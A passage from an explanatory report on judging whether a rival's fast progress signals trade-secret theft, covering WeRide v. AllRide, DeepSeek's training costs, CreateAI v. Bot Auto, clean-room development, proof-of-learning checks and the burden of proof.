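"Impossible" would mean an infinite likelihood ratio. But if there was even a 20% chance that an honest company in AllRide's position could have shown the same video, the ratio was at most 5.

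The position of the radar was better evidence. AllRide put it at the front centre of the roof, where WeRide did, while most developers put it on the bumper or the rear-view mirror. Walter saw no inherent benefit in the roof position, but WeRide's code for interpreting the radar would only be useful with the radar there. AllRide replied with a picture of a Waymo car that also had radar on its roof, but further back. Like the 1,017th batch in the hypothetical recipe, the front-centre position is an arbitrary choice that a competitor has little reason to make unless it is using something that depends on it.

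In April 2019 Davila granted WeRide a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. He relied on the combination of Huang's senior technical role, the video, the radar, and the likelihood that the companies knew or had reason to know what Huang had done. Jones Day's *Court Grants Rare Preliminary Injunction to Autonomous Vehicle Company WeRide* quotes him as accepting that "implausibly fast development of technology" can contribute to such a finding. The order barred Huang and the two companies from using WeRide's confidential information, required them to preserve their records, and allowed each side to examine the other's source code. Davila refused a trade-secret injunction against Wang, who denied having any role in the technical work.

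### What AllRide destroyed

AllRide then made it impossible to find out whether the inference was right. After the injunction, it left in place a policy of deleting all emails after 90 days, according to Winston & Strawn's *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions* (2020). It discovered three months later that emails were still being deleted, and waited another two months to tell the court. It also destroyed entire email accounts. Employees moved to an app with disappearing messages, according to National Law Review's *Self-Driving Cars and Auto-Deletes*, and Huang altered and deleted source code on his AllRide laptop. The lost emails included weekly engineering reports, which would have shown how the company developed its software.

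In April 2020, Judge Davila granted WeRide's motion for sanctions in the District Court's *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (2020). He ordered the clerk to enter default against AllRide, Wang and Huang, so they could no longer contest the claims. He held Wang responsible as AllRide's chief executive, a year after Wang had denied holding any formal position there. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Autonomous vehicle competitors resolve trade secrets case colored by staggering spoliation* (2020) reports that the two sides then settled.

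The 2018 source code that AllRide handed over didn't match the abilities the company had advertised. One explanation is that AllRide produced altered or incomplete code, and WeRide did have forensic evidence of changes made after the injunction. The other is that the car could do less than the video suggested. A company trying to recruit engineers will naturally show its best run, and a video that short can leave out failures. In that case AllRide hadn't developed anything implausibly fast, and the strongest-sounding part of WeRide's argument was wrong, even if Huang had taken everything WeRide said he had.

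The court couldn't choose between these explanations. DisputeSoft, a firm that analyses software for litigation, notes that the deletions made it impossible to verify that the code was authentic. The court entered the default to punish AllRide for destroying evidence. The default is some evidence that the company had something to hide, but it isn't a finding that ten weeks was too short.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

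DeepSeek's R1 became famous in January 2025 as a reasoning model that approached OpenAI's o1 and had apparently cost $5.6 million. Few Westerners had heard of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and it seemed to have matched a leading US lab for a small fraction of the money. Many people concluded that it must have cheated.

The figure is for V3, on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 2.788 million hours of use on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

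2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips, on which the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million. Many newspapers were therefore wrong to compare the $5.6 million with other companies' annual budgets. In a later paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $294,000.

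V3 still used little compute, and the size of the jump depends on which model it is compared with. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 11.5 times as many as V3. V3 came out five months later and beat it on most benchmarks. The formula predicts that a reduction in compute that large takes 16 months, so five months of progress leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Theft from Meta can't explain it, because Meta had published the model's weights. A better explanation is that Meta chose a simple design that uses every weight for each token, while V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only about one in eighteen of its weights for each token.

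That January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. He wrote that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was close to the level of US models seven to ten months older. If Sonnet cost $30 million and the gap was eight and a half months, the unexplained factor is only 1.5. Amodei concluded that V3 was roughly on trend. He had an interest in that conclusion, because he was arguing that DeepSeek's success was no reason to give up restrictions on chip exports. But his comparison is fairer than the one with Llama, because he chose an efficient model and counted from when Anthropic trained it, not released it.

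The speed of DeepSeek's reasoning model looks more suspicious, but as with WeRide, the gap between releases understates the development time. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. On 20 November, just under ten weeks later, DeepSeek released a preview of R1 that it said performed about as well on competition mathematics. DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning method it would use for R1 in February 2024, so it had been working on the central technique for at least seven months before o1-preview appeared. In this method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

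DeepSeek trained V3 by rewarding correct answers and the right format, without showing it any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71% on a US mathematics competition. DeepSeek published the method and the weights, and within weeks other researchers had reproduced the effect in much smaller models. This is good evidence of real innovation, or at least competence. Moonshot released a comparable reasoning model on the same day as R1, which makes it less likely that a single stolen secret explains the jump.

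None of this rules out harvesting. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and the joint advisory of September 2026 repeated the accusation on a larger scale. DeepSeek replied in *Nature* that it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that its web data contained many of them. Rawat and colleagues' test with o1's special characters points to a closer connection than web data alone would explain. However, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't have copied that part through ordinary use.

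DeepSeek probably learned something from OpenAI's models, and it probably also did most of the engineering itself. The evidence that it learned from OpenAI's models comes from accounts and from the model's text. The low cost and quick release add very little to that evidence, because a capable lab could have achieved roughly the same with published methods.

### The usual lag between US and Chinese labs

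Investigators can also compare a rival's speed with how long such companies normally take to catch up. Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. That is close to Amodei's figure for V3. The June 2026 leaderboard that placed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5 suggests a smaller gap, but a single leaderboard is weaker evidence than an index built from many benchmarks, because a rival can train for the test.

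The leading companies are even closer together. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier advances 0.55 units a year, so the gap was a little over four months of progress. If an owner's lead is normally four months, it isn't unusual for a rival to catch up in three.

These lags are measured between public models. A company that keeps its best model for internal use has a longer lead than the figures show, and if it releases the model late, competitors appear to catch up faster than they did.

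The historical lag may be shorter because some labs took from others. If Chinese labs have been harvesting answers since late 2024, as the US agencies allege, seven months is roughly how long a lab takes when it harvests, so a new rival that also harvests would look normal. A clean baseline requires labs known to have worked alone, and it is hard to be sure that any did.

### When AI does the research

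Walter's estimate in the WeRide case assumed that people would write the software. By 2026 AI systems were doing much of this work. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and a typical engineer there merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

A lab can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering about 1.6 times as fast at a leading lab but speeds up overall progress by only 15–20%. The overall gain is smaller because engineers are only part of the research staff, experiments still need chips, and some progress comes from larger training runs. The estimate may already be out of date, since the models keep improving.

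The effect on the baseline depends heavily on the true figure. The table shows what happens with the same rival, which has a tenth of the owner's compute, if AI speeds up the rival's algorithmic progress while the owner's existing model stays the same.

| Speed-up of the rival's research | Expected time to catch up | Unexplained factor after three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 6.4 |
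| 1.2 times | 13 months | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 8 months | 4.1 |
| 5 times | 3 months | 1.1 |

If a rival's research becomes 1.2 times as fast, it is still nearly as surprising for the rival to match a company's capability within three months. A match that quick is normal when research is five times as fast, so it is no longer evidence that the rival took anything.

AI also shortens the time it takes to turn a published idea into a working system. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. A rival could therefore have a method running a few days after reading about it, whether in a published paper or a stolen document.

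A lab with a strong internal model may speed up its research much more than one that relies on public tools, and outsiders have no good way to measure either speedup. The rival may also have used the owner's model as a research assistant, as SenseTime's engineers allegedly did with Claude.

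## How independent development is shown

A rival that caught up quickly through its own work can support its account with records of what it tried, when it tried it, and what it paid for. Outsiders normally can't see these records, so an honest company can look guilty until it has to open its files in a dispute.

### Why the same idea turns up twice

Researchers who have never met often make the same discovery at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton called these cases "multiples" and argued that they were the normal pattern in science. In the early 1960s he and Elinor Barber examined 264 of them, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest three or more. Mark Lemley, the Stanford law professor who commented on Apple's suit, found in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that two or more people had independently come up with most famous inventions, including the telephone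 and the light bulb, at nearly the same time. These inventors were working on the same problem and building on the same earlier advances.

The variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and generate similar examples, is a well-documented case of independent development in AI. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted a paper on it in December 2013. Less than four weeks later, Danilo Rezende and two colleagues at DeepMind in London posted essentially the same technique. Kingma and Welling wrote in a later version of their paper that the London group had developed its work independently.

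The more often companies discover the same method independently, the less a rival's use of it suggests theft, even if the number of thefts stays the same. Suppose 5 of 100 rivals have stolen a training method and now use it. If only 2% of the other 95 would discover it themselves within a year, about two more rivals will be using it, and the chance that a given user stole it is 72%. If 40% would discover it, 38 more will be using it, and the chance falls to 12%.

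For most methods, nobody knows how likely a particular competitor is to find the same idea independently within a year. Lists of multiples, which are discoveries credited to more than one person working independently, show only that such coincidences happen. Some of the listed cases may not be coincidences. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, and a patent examiner later swore, contradicting his earlier statements, that he had shown Gray's filing to Bell. Multiples also don't explain why two companies would share an arbitrary detail, such as skipping every 1,017th batch.

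### What honest work leaves behind

| Record | What it can show | Who else may hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment logs | When the team tried each setting, and the result | Often nobody |
| Failed runs | Dead ends that the company paid to explore | The cloud provider, as usage data |
| Code history | How the program grew, change by change | A code-hosting service |
| Checkpoints (weights saved during training) | The path from random weights to the finished model | A storage provider |
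| Compute bills | How many chips the company used, and for how long | The cloud provider and the bank |

Lu and Yoches, writing for the law firm Finnegan, note that the accused controls the evidence of independent development and doesn't have to rely on the owner's documents. It also doesn't matter how the owner defines its secrets if the accused can show that it used none of the owner's information. The best records show that the work was finished before the alleged theft. For example, if a method was already in the code in January, an engineer who arrived in March can't have brought it.

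A complete trail of records is expensive to forge because the records have to agree with each other. Suppose a rival says it found a method through 40 training runs last spring, each using 64 chips for 50 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, those runs would have cost $256,000. Each run should have a configuration file, a log with plausible timings, an entry in the cluster's schedule, and checkpoints that reproduce the logged scores when loaded. A forger could carry out the runs now for $256,000, but the cloud provider would have no billing record of them from last spring.

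Written records of development are becoming much easier to fake. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, accepts whatever date the user gives it. An AI tool can produce a year of plausible notes, code changes and complaints about failed experiments in an afternoon. Investigators should therefore rely more on records held outside the company.

A company can prepare to show independent development by sending a hash of its records to an outside timestamping service each week. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but with the timestamp it can later prove that the file existed by that date. It can't prove who wrote the file, so a thief could timestamp a stolen document too.

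A rival can also run genuine experiments after starting from a stolen hint. If the winning setting first appears in its records, already complete, in the week after a hire, even many later runs don't show where the setting came from. An investigator should find the first mention of the idea and look for what led to it.

### Clean rooms and new hires

Some companies plan for an accusation before they start work. IPWatchdog's *Planning for Independent Development* (2023) explains that the owner of a secret has the burden of proof, but "all eyes will be on the defendant" if it had trusted access to the secret and later sold a similar product. The defendant then needs a convincing account of how it developed the product.

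A company can create that account by using a clean room. One team studies the product the company wants to match and writes a specification of what the new version must do. A lawyer removes anything confidential from it. A second team, whose members have never seen the owner's private material, builds the new version from the specification alone, and the company records everything that passes between the teams. The first team must have acquired its knowledge lawfully, because a specification based on a stolen training recipe would pass the secret to the second team in different words.

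A company can also use a clean room to measure how similar independently developed products would be. In the 1980s Intel accused the Japanese company NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC had an engineer write new microcode in a clean room, and the result also resembled Intel's. In 1989 a federal judge took this as strong evidence that the similarities came from the constraints of the hardware. That was a copyright case, but an AI company could test a disputed training method the same way by giving outside engineers the same problem and seeing how many choose the same solution. Any AI coding assistants the engineers used would also need to have had no exposure to the owner's code.

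Screening new hires is cheaper but weaker. Bot Auto, a US company that develops self-driving trucks, describes its procedures in its *Brief of Appellee* (2025), filed in a trade secret case. New employees complete two questionnaires, one before they join, and certify that they won't use confidential information from elsewhere. USB drives don't work on the company's system, and bulk uploads or downloads trigger an alarm.

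A signed promise is poor evidence that a hire brought no secrets, since Ding signed a false statement at Google and xAI says that Li did the same. It is better evidence that the company didn't want them. Keeping a hire away for a few months from work that closely matches their old job would give better protection, but the company would lose much of the experience it was paying for.

### CreateAI v. Bot Auto

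Bot Auto's founder, Xiaodi Hou, previously co-founded TuSimple, which in 2018 ran the first demonstration of a self-driving truck travelling between two freight hubs. TuSimple's board dismissed him as chief executive in October 2022. The company left the US trucking business in 2023, moved into animation and video games, and renamed itself CreateAI. Hou started Bot Auto in 2023, and 30 to 40 former TuSimple employees joined him.

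CreateAI sued in October 2024, arguing that Bot Auto's reported success "could not be even colorably true" unless Bot Auto was using CreateAI's secrets. WeRide had made a similar argument based on AllRide's speed. Transport Topics' *Former TuSimple CEO Hou Scores Legal Victory Against Company* lists three groups of alleged secrets, covering the trucks' sensors and perception, their decision-making, and their safety systems. The alleged secrets included TuSimple's scheme for labelling the road footage it trained its networks on.

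Bot Auto replied that it had built a different kind of system and couldn't use TuSimple's methods. The comparison comes from its brief:

| | TuSimple | Bot Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Several convolutional networks, which detect patterns in images | One transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT |
| Training | People labelled objects in the footage by hand | The network learned mostly by predicting hidden images |
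| Combining sensors | A separate step to merge the networks' results | No separate step |
| Software platform | 100–200 employees, more than a year | Eight employees, four months, with open-source tools |

The last row also gives an innocent explanation for Bot Auto's speed. Hou testified that TuSimple's source code would be useless to him even if he had a copy. CreateAI's only witness was its chief executive, Cheng Lu, who had joined as finance chief. According to Bot Auto, he admitted having no evidence that any document had passed between the companies.

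Some of Bot Auto's account deserves scepticism. Bot Auto says in its brief that the transformer architecture it uses became available in late 2022, but Google researchers had published it in 2017. Lu also testified that TuSimple had explored transformers, though he acknowledged that its Chinese arm had done the work, which reached the US only in 2023, after Hou's dismissal. If Hou had somehow obtained that work, the difference between the two companies' older and newer designs would be no defence.

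Bot Auto says it offered CreateAI its entire source code for review and that CreateAI never looked at it. If so, the offer is good evidence of confidence, because a guilty company would be taking a large risk by making it. But the claim appears only in Bot Auto's brief, which misstates a ruling in the case. The brief says the trial judge denied CreateAI's motion to dismiss Bot Auto's counterclaims, but she granted part of it, according to her opinion in *CreateAI Holdings v. Bot Auto* (Texas Business Court, 2025).

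After a two-day hearing, Judge Sofia Adrogué refused CreateAI a temporary injunction on 28 December 2024. A Texas appeals court upheld her decision on 15 September 2026. 600 Commerce, a blog about Texas business cases, quotes its reasons:

- **Sensors.** CreateAI had shown their types and positions to investors in 2022, so they might be "no more secret than side-view mirrors".
- **Labelling.** There was evidence that CreateAI's conventions were "of no use to Bot Auto", because its transformer didn't need large-scale manual labelling.
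- **Safety.** Having backup systems isn't a secret. The companies' steering requirements differed, and even identical requirements would describe a standard and not the means of reaching it.

CreateAI pointed out that both companies sorted data into "red" and "green" classes. Brown (2026) reports in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* that the court didn't consider this evidence that Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's much more detailed labelling scheme. The court also doubted that CreateAI faced any harm that a reasonable royalty couldn't repair. According to Texas Lawbook, CreateAI's lawyer had argued that without an injunction he had "no control over what they do" with the secrets.

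The appeals court decided only whether Judge Adrogué had abused her discretion on preliminary evidence. It didn't find that Bot Auto took nothing, and Brown stresses that the court made no rule that obsolete secrets lose their protection.

Incompatibility is still strong evidence because it is hard to fake. A company can write false notes, but an expert can run its trucks' system and see what kind of network it uses. In an invented example, 60% of companies that never used the labelling scheme would build a system that doesn't need one, compared with 5% of companies that did use it. Finding such a system divides the odds that a company used the scheme by 12, so a 30% probability falls to about 3%.

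A different design clears a rival only of using secrets that don't fit that design. Raw road footage or a list of rare hazards would help to train either kind of network. Bot Auto itself mentions tumbleweed and a person in a wheelchair in its brief as classic difficult cases.

### Comparing secrets without sharing them

A neutral expert could compare two companies' code and records in private, as with their weights. A careful comparison would go roughly like this:

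1. The owner gives the expert a list of its secrets and the details that would suggest copying, before anyone examines the rival's files.
2. Both companies deposit their code, experiment logs and checkpoints, with hashes so that nobody can change them later.
3. The expert checks that the rival's deposit is complete, by building the product from it and comparing the logs with bills obtained directly from the cloud provider.
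4. The expert sets aside open-source code, standard settings and anything else both companies could have obtained elsewhere.
5. The expert compares the rest, and also compares the owner's files with those of an uninvolved company, to see how many matches arise innocently.
6. The court and the companies' outside lawyers receive the matches and their dates. Neither company's engineers see the other's files.

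The third step guards against the problem in WeRide's case, where the code that AllRide produced didn't match its advertised abilities. The fifth step is probably the hardest to arrange, because an uninvolved AI company has little reason to lend its code.

Software can do a first comparison so that not even the expert has to read the code. Each company breaks its code into short overlapping pieces, replaces the variable names with standard ones, and calculates a hash of each piece using a secret key that both companies share. The expert then looks for hashes that appear on both lists. This finds copied passages but misses code that an AI tool has thoroughly rewritten, so finding no matches isn't enough to clear a company.

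Courts already appoint outsiders for similar work. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 software case, a computer scientist from MIT advised the trial judge. More recently, a California trial court ordered third-party audits to make sure that XP Power, a maker of components for chip factories, had stopped using a competitor's files, according to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026).

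### Proving that a model came from a stated training run

An expert who has the checkpoints can test whether they really led to the finished model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, proposed a formal way to do this. While training, the developer records

- the training dataset,
- the weights at regular intervals, and
- which examples it used, in what order, between one saved set of weights and the next.

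A verifier picks some of these intervals, loads the weights from the start of each, and repeats the training with the recorded examples. Rounding differences between chips mean that the result won't be identical, so an interval passes if

distance between the retrained and the recorded weights ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance for ordinary hardware noise. A thief who has only the finished weights has no such history. Jia and colleagues argued that inventing one would cost at least as much as training the model.

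Other researchers soon undermined that argument. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described an attack that invents random intermediate weights, then adjusts the training examples so that each set of weights appears to lead to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented attacks that produce false training histories with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. It concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

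*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines several checks. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier repeats only a few intervals of the training run. Every interval gets tests that need less compute, such as looking for sudden changes in the model's performance or unusually large changes in its weights. The researchers say that the combined checks catch every attack published by then.

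Tests that take little compute matter because a thief may need to fake very little of the training history. Suppose the history has 10,000 intervals and the verifier retrains 60 chosen at random, which takes about 0.6% of the original training compute. If 5% of the intervals are false, the verifier has a 95% chance of picking at least one. But a thief could train a poor model honestly and then switch to the stolen weights in a single interval. The verifier would then have only a 0.6% chance of picking that interval, whereas measuring the change in weights would reveal a huge jump.

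*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery would make it appear that a model both was and wasn't trained on certain examples. It also argues that a strict verifier could detect the existing forgeries, because they don't reproduce the recorded training steps closely enough. Checking training records therefore still has some use, but it isn't guaranteed to catch a new attack.

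Scale is also an obstacle, since saving a one-terabyte model 10,000 times would take ten petabytes of storage. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests using these proofs in disputes over stolen models, but lists both scale and resistance to forgery as unsolved. In 2025, Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed a less demanding test based on training order. If the developer's log is accurate, the model should have memorized the later examples slightly better than the earlier ones. A forger could get round this by measuring what the model has memorized and writing the log to fit, so the developer would need to have timestamped the order of its data before training. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have relied on a proof of this kind.

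Even a perfect proof would show only that the rival trained the weights itself. It could have done so with a stolen recipe.

### Who has to prove it

In US courts, the owner generally has to prove that the rival did not develop the method independently, so the owner loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Moore v. Kulicke & Soffa* (2003), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law, held that the accused only has to produce some evidence of its own development, according to IP Litigator (2003). The owner must then persuade the jury that the evidence is wrong. A California appeals court reached the same conclusion that year, according to *Sargent Fletcher, Inc. v. Able Corp* by GMSR, a law firm that represented the winning side.

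An owner can meet this burden with positive evidence, such as a rival's internal message that cites the owner's document, although Mondaq's *Burden of proof and the defense of independent development* describes the burden as proving a negative. The rule helps explain why Tesla was denied an injunction in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Denied Injunction in Robotics Startup Trade Secrets Suit* (2025) reports that Tesla adequately identified its secrets and showed that it would probably suffer irreparable harm, but failed to show that it was likely to prove misappropriation.

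Federal law also requires the owner to prove that the secret wasn't "readily ascertainable", meaning that others couldn't easily have found it by lawful means. In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial in Comet's case against XP Power because the trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets were easy to find. Comet had won $40 million and more than $17 million in legal fees in an unusually blatant case. Three engineers had left Comet for XP with thousands of confidential files and delivered complete designs in nine days. One of them, while still at Comet, had offered a recruiter a "turnkey" design in a recorded call. One of the three appeals judges dissented because he thought a properly instructed jury would probably have reached the same verdict.

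WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) explains that the test is what another expert could have learned, regardless of what the defendant did. If several labs found the same method independently, that therefore helps a defendant even when the evidence of theft is strong. It doesn't decide the case, because the trial judge's definition of "readily ascertainable" covered only what someone could find "without significant difficulty, effort, or expense". A training method that three labs each discovered after months of costly experiments could still qualify as a trade secret.

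China's rules are less favourable to the accused. Under a 2019 amendment to its unfair competition law, a trade secret's owner that provides preliminary evidence of access and a close match can make the accused show that it didn't take the secret. Scholars disagree about how far the burden of proof shifts.

Missing records are weak evidence of guilt if they disappeared before anyone expected a dispute. If 60% of honest companies and 80% of guilty ones lack a complete history, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3. Deleting records after the owner's lawyers have written is much stronger evidence. If 2% of honest companies and 30% of guilty ones would do that, the ratio is 15.

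US federal courts also treat careless loss of records differently from deliberate loss. Once a company should expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If it carelessly loses records that can't be replaced, the judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records before entering default, as in WeRide's case, or telling the jury to assume the records were unfavourable. An honest rival that has lost its experiment logs should ask its cloud provider for the old usage records before those are lost too.
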